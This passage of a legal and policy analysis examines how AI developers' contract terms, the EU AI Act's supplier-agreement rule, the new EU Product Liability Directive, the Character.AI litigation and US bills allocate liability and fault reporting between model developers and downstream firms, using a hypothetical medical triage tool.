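EU law doesn't clearly require the developer to correct the misread phrase, but the software firm could ask for a contract in which the developer promises to do so. If the developer breaks that promise or never makes it, the injured patient may still be able to sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit may push each company to do its part.

### Developers' standard terms

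A small software firm usually accepts a developer's standard terms with a click. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose and where a person should review them. The customer must also warn its own users to check factual statements before relying on them. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of answers. OpenAI replaced that agreement in January 2026. The new version still caps what a customer can recover at a year's fees, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

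Meta leaves even more to the firms that use its open-weight Llama 4 models. Its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* provides the models "as is" and has the licensee assume the risks of using them. In the model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Developer Responsibility for Safety Testing*, Meta tells firms to do "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications" before deployment. According to the copy of the card in NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta tested the model's image understanding on no more than five images at once, so a firm that wants to use more must do further tests.

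| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Customer judges whether answers suit its use | Customer evaluates accuracy and suitability | Licensee tests its own application |
| Monitoring | Customer answers questions about its compliance with the usage policy | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Licensee bears the risks of its use |
| Incident notice | Customer reports a compromised account or an attack on the service | Customer reports unauthorised access | Meta asks for reports of bugs and other problems that could lead to a breach of its use policy |
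| Suspension | For policy breaches, attacks, legal bars, a large rise in costs or the loss of a supplier | For breaches, legal requirements or security emergencies | Meta can't switch off a downloaded copy |
| Claims by outsiders | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; customer covers claims about its data or forbidden uses | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims; customer covers claims about its applications, content or breaches | Licensee covers claims arising from its use |

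None of these terms requires a customer to report harm to a patient. If the triage firm told Anthropic about the misread phrase, its message would count as feedback, which is voluntary and which Anthropic may use without owing the customer anything. The request for bug reports in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is broader, although Meta has the least power to correct copies already in use.

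The developers promise little about faults in return. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to email customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and customers could then end the contract. An update that changed the ranking of one patient in 2,000 would be very unlikely to qualify. Customers could also ask once a year for independent audits of OpenAI's security, but these don't test whether a model understands emergency notes.

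### Who pays under these terms

The last row of the table concerns indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of a claim against someone else. Suppose the triage firm pays OpenAI €60,000 a year, and the patient wins €500,000 from the firm because of the misread phrase. Under the May 2025 agreement, the firm could recover no more than €60,000 from OpenAI unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the patient sued OpenAI instead, the firm might have to pay the full €500,000, because the claim would concern the firm's application and the cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

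Anthropic's terms have a similar cap but a narrower customer indemnity. The triage firm would have to cover claims about a forbidden use or about data it had supplied. A broad reading of "data" might include the nurse's note, though the patient's complaint would be about the ranking. Meta's licence has the broadest indemnity. A clause quoted by ConductAtlas makes the licensee cover any third-party claim related to its use of the model.

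Terms like these weaken the developer's financial reason to look for rare faults, since most of the cost falls on its customer. They give the triage firm a reason to test carefully, but testing won't let it correct the base model.

Some buyers get better terms. In the version of its agreement that the US government approved in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's duty to indemnify it and its own right to suspend the service for a breach of policy. It also lifted the cap on its liability for deaths and injuries caused by its negligence. Bargaining power may not explain all of these changes, because federal law generally forbids agencies to make open-ended promises to pay. But the terms show that a developer can accept more liability for injuries and still sell its product.

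### The agreement that the AI Act requires

Once the high-risk duties start, accepting standard terms like these with a click may no longer be enough. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it to agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will give. That help must be in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art. The AI Office may recommend template terms, but companies won't have to use them.

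Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Developers of open-weight general-purpose models therefore aren't exempt, but they can hardly negotiate an agreement with everyone who downloads their models. The Act doesn't specify whether accepting a licence on a website would count as an agreement.

The Act also doesn't specify what information suppliers must share or how companies should pass it along a long value chain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, tries to fill these gaps. CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though it states that those members aren't responsible for the paper's contents. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models and builds products on them, so it has an interest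 in how far a supplier's duties extend.

### Direct and chain-based information

Schnurr compares two ways for companies to share information. In a bilateral arrangement, every supplier deals directly with the provider of the high-risk product. In a chain-based arrangement, each company deals only with its own suppliers and customers and passes on what they need.

If the triage firm had built its assistant on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses an OpenAI model, it would need agreements with both Microsoft and OpenAI under the bilateral arrangement. Under the chain-based one, it would deal with Microsoft, which would get the necessary information from OpenAI.

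Article 25(4) fits the bilateral arrangement better because it mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers. But Schnurr prefers the chain. An AI agent may use several models and outside websites while it works, so its provider may be unable to identify every supplier, and a search engine may not know that a hiring tool is using it. A chain needs fewer agreements and can use existing contracts.

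The triage firm needs help from suppliers further up the chain, but the Act largely leaves open what those suppliers owe one another. Schnurr therefore wants guidance on how far the duties should pass along the chain. Each link also adds delay. Suppose the triage firm reaches its model through a cloud host, and each company takes three days to handle a message. The host forwards the firm's question on day three, the developer replies on day six, and the host passes on the reply on day nine, which leaves the firm one day if it has ten days to report an incident.

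Confidentiality clauses can stop a developer's warnings from reaching the deployer's customers. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer may share Anthropic's confidential information only with its own staff, agents and advisers, unless the law requires disclosure. If Anthropic described a weakness to the triage firm in confidence, the firm might not be free to warn the hospitals.

### What suppliers should share, and when

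Schnurr also distinguishes information that a supplier sends on its own initiative ("push") from information that the provider requests ("pull"). Push suits facts the provider wouldn't know to ask about, such as an update that changes how the model reads certain phrases. Pull suits questions that arise from a particular use. Schnurr wants agreements to combine them, and the paper's lists for monitoring, incidents and records divide roughly as follows:

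| Purpose | Supplier sends unprompted | Provider requests |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after sale | Newly found risks, performance limits and security weaknesses; changes in the component's intended purpose; updates and patches | Details about a problem that has appeared in use |
| Serious incidents | Incidents in any product that uses the same component; corrections and recall decisions | Facts needed to investigate a suspected incident |
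| Records | Whether the supplier keeps logs of the product's use | The relevant logs, with safeguards for trade secrets |

Sharing incidents from other products would help most with the misread phrase. If the insurer's software supplier had already reported it, the developer would tell the triage firm before another patient was harmed. Schnurr also wants developers to hear about incidents their models contributed to. But Article 25(4) obliges suppliers to help providers, not the reverse, so the triage firm would owe the developer a report only if their contract required one.

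Some information is too sensitive to send to every customer. A developer might publish its model's general purpose, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and show details of a security weakness only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Companies could agree in their contracts to use a third party, but the law would need some clarification, because Article 25(4) doesn't provide for a supplier to meet its duty by informing a regulator instead of its customer.

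In Schnurr's reading, suppliers would have to answer only requests that are necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and the provider can ask for more when the component has more influence on the product's risks. The triage firm would have a strong claim under this test, because the base model produces the ranking. A company that supplied only the assistant's spell-checker could refuse most requests.

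### Suppliers that rule out high-risk uses

Schnurr would limit these duties to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could also avoid them by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in its terms, unless it already had such a contract and had knowingly accepted the use, for example by marketing its model to hospitals for triage.

Article 25(4) contains no such exclusion, though the Act has one for companies when others turn their ordinary systems into high-risk ones. Schnurr would add one to Article 25(4) because uncertain or excessive duties could lead suppliers to withdraw from fields such as medicine, where AI may do a lot of good. A search engine also shouldn't have to meet hospital standards just because an agent consults it.

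Some developers already exclude medical uses. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbid customers from using the service in clinical practice or in any product that needs a medical-device regulator's approval. The March 2026 version keeps this ban, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. The triage firm would have to choose another supplier or break its contract.

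OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are less clear. They state that OpenAI doesn't intend its services for diagnosing or treating patients, but they also make customers who use the services in medicine responsible for following the law. Their special terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare tell clinicians to verify its information and not rely mainly on its answers when deciding about a patient. Under Schnurr's test, the general disclaimer might not relieve OpenAI of its duties to a customer it had knowingly supplied for triage.

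The exclusion is reasonable if the developer enforces it, because cutting off triage firms keeps the model from being used to rank patients. But a developer that bans triage, takes a triage firm's money and never checks how the model is used would escape the duty to help while its model still ranked patients. Schnurr's exception would apply only if someone could show that the developer knew about the use, which gives the developer a reason not to check.

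### Bargaining power and people outside the contract

Product makers have an incentive to choose suppliers that help them comply, but Schnurr accepts that unequal power and information may prevent a fair agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may fail just when a serious incident occurs. Schnurr therefore wants agreements to cover cases where a supplier can't or won't help, and wants regulators to consider further mechanisms as a backstop.

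The triage firm has little bargaining power. If it asked a large developer to keep logs for six months and answer questions within three days, the developer could refuse and lose only one small customer. Anthropic can also change its standard terms with 30 days' notice. Model contract terms from the AI Office would give the firm a standard to cite, but they would be voluntary, so a developer that doesn't need the sale could still refuse them.

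A contract binds only the companies that sign it. The triage firm's agreement can require the developer to warn the firm, but it doesn't give the insurer, the pharmacy or their suppliers any right to the same warning. The patient has no contract with the developer. Outsiders also might not learn from a dispute between the firm and the developer, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms both require private arbitration for most disputes.

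### How drug inspectors check agreements

Drug regulators also rely on contracts between companies, but their inspectors can ask a marketing authorisation holder for its safety agreements with partners and check whether the partners followed them. If a distributor's records show that it forwarded 40 reports and the holder's database contains 37, an inspector can ask what happened to the other three.

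The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, has listed contracts and agreements as a separate category in its published inspection findings. Common faults include missing or outdated agreements, and agreements that don't state who must forward a report or by when. So even companies that expect inspections don't always keep their agreements in order. EU rules in force since February 2026 make such faults easier to find by requiring subcontracts to allow audits and inspections.

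A good agreement doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise a safety report, as Roche's unassessed reports showed. The AI Act requires a written agreement but doesn't require the triage firm and its model developer to audit each other. An AI regulator could borrow the simplest part of a drug inspection and compare the faults a software firm says it reported with those its model developer says it received.

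### Google's role in the Character.AI case

A company can be liable to an injured person with whom it has no contract. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which did not run the app. The founders of Character Technologies had worked on language models at Google, and she alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing services to the product.

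In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, including claims against Google. Garcia alleged that Google was liable as the maker of a component because it substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. Garcia also alleged that Google knew the product was dangerous and helped Character Technologies anyway. Judge Conway decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case.

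No jury tested the claims, because Google, Character Technologies and the founders agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling therefore shows that a supplier can face such a claim, but not that it would lose. Google's close ties to Character Technologies also make the case a poor guide to the liability of a developer that only sells access through a standard interface.

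The ruling has mixed effects on candour. If a supplier's liability depends on what it knew and how much it took part in the design, its lawyers may advise it to stay away from customers' products and ask few questions. That would discourage the cooperation the triage firm needs. But once the firm has reported the misread phrase in writing, the developer can no longer claim it didn't know, so it has a strong reason to act. The ruling thus gives downstream firms more reason to report faults than it gives developers to look for them. Because the settlement was confidential, other companies that build companion chatbots learned nothing from it.

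### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can presume some of this in difficult technical cases.

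The directive also covers component makers. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, both manufacturers can be liable, provided the component was integrated within the product manufacturer's control. The patient could then claim the full amount from either the triage firm or the developer. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the firm's design or instructions. For instance, if the firm's program had cut off the end of the nurse's note, the developer shouldn't have to pay for harm caused by the missing text.

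Companies can't use a contract to exclude this liability to the patient, but contracts may still affect who pays in the end. If the triage firm paid the patient €500,000 and then sought the money from its developer, the developer would probably invoke its cap. The directive expressly lets a small software company and its customer agree that the customer won't seek such repayment. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the product.

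Because liability doesn't depend on carelessness, a developer gains less by avoiding knowledge of a fault than it would in a negligence case. It can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but not because its staff failed to look. Manufacturers can also be liable if a product becomes unsafe because they didn't supply a necessary software update within their control. A developer that hosts its model therefore has a reason to fix the misread phrase.

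The effect on early reporting is weaker. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume the product defective if the company refuses, so destroying or hiding records is risky. But a court can use these powers only after someone has been hurt and has sued. Before then, a company may fear that an incident report will help a future claimant. American drug law reduces this fear by not treating a report as an admission, but the directive has no equivalent rule for AI incidents.

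### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not settled how far AI developers should be liable. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users and would allow lawsuits over defective design and failure to warn. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act has a similar general aim. The White House framework, also from March 2026, would restrict the states' power to penalise developers.

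Two 2025 bills deal more directly with contracts and disclosure. One, the AI LEAD Act from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers over defective AI products and bar developers from unreasonably limiting that liability in their contracts with deployers. If it covered the triage firm's contract, a liability cap of one year's fees might not be enforceable.

Liability for failure to warn gives developers a good reason to tell customers about faults they know of. It can also produce too many warnings, because a developer that lists every conceivable error has a better defence than one that leaves something out. The triage firm might receive 300 pages of possible failures and miss the line about abbreviations. A developer that fears its test results will appear in court may also test less or write less down.

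Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead reward disclosure. It would protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish specified information about their models and document known failures. A developer would have to update this documentation within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure, or risk losing the protection if the omission caused harm. This would encourage a developer to publish the misread phrase soon after learning of it. But the patient might be unable to sue the company that could have corrected the fault, and a developer that never looked for it would have nothing to disclose.
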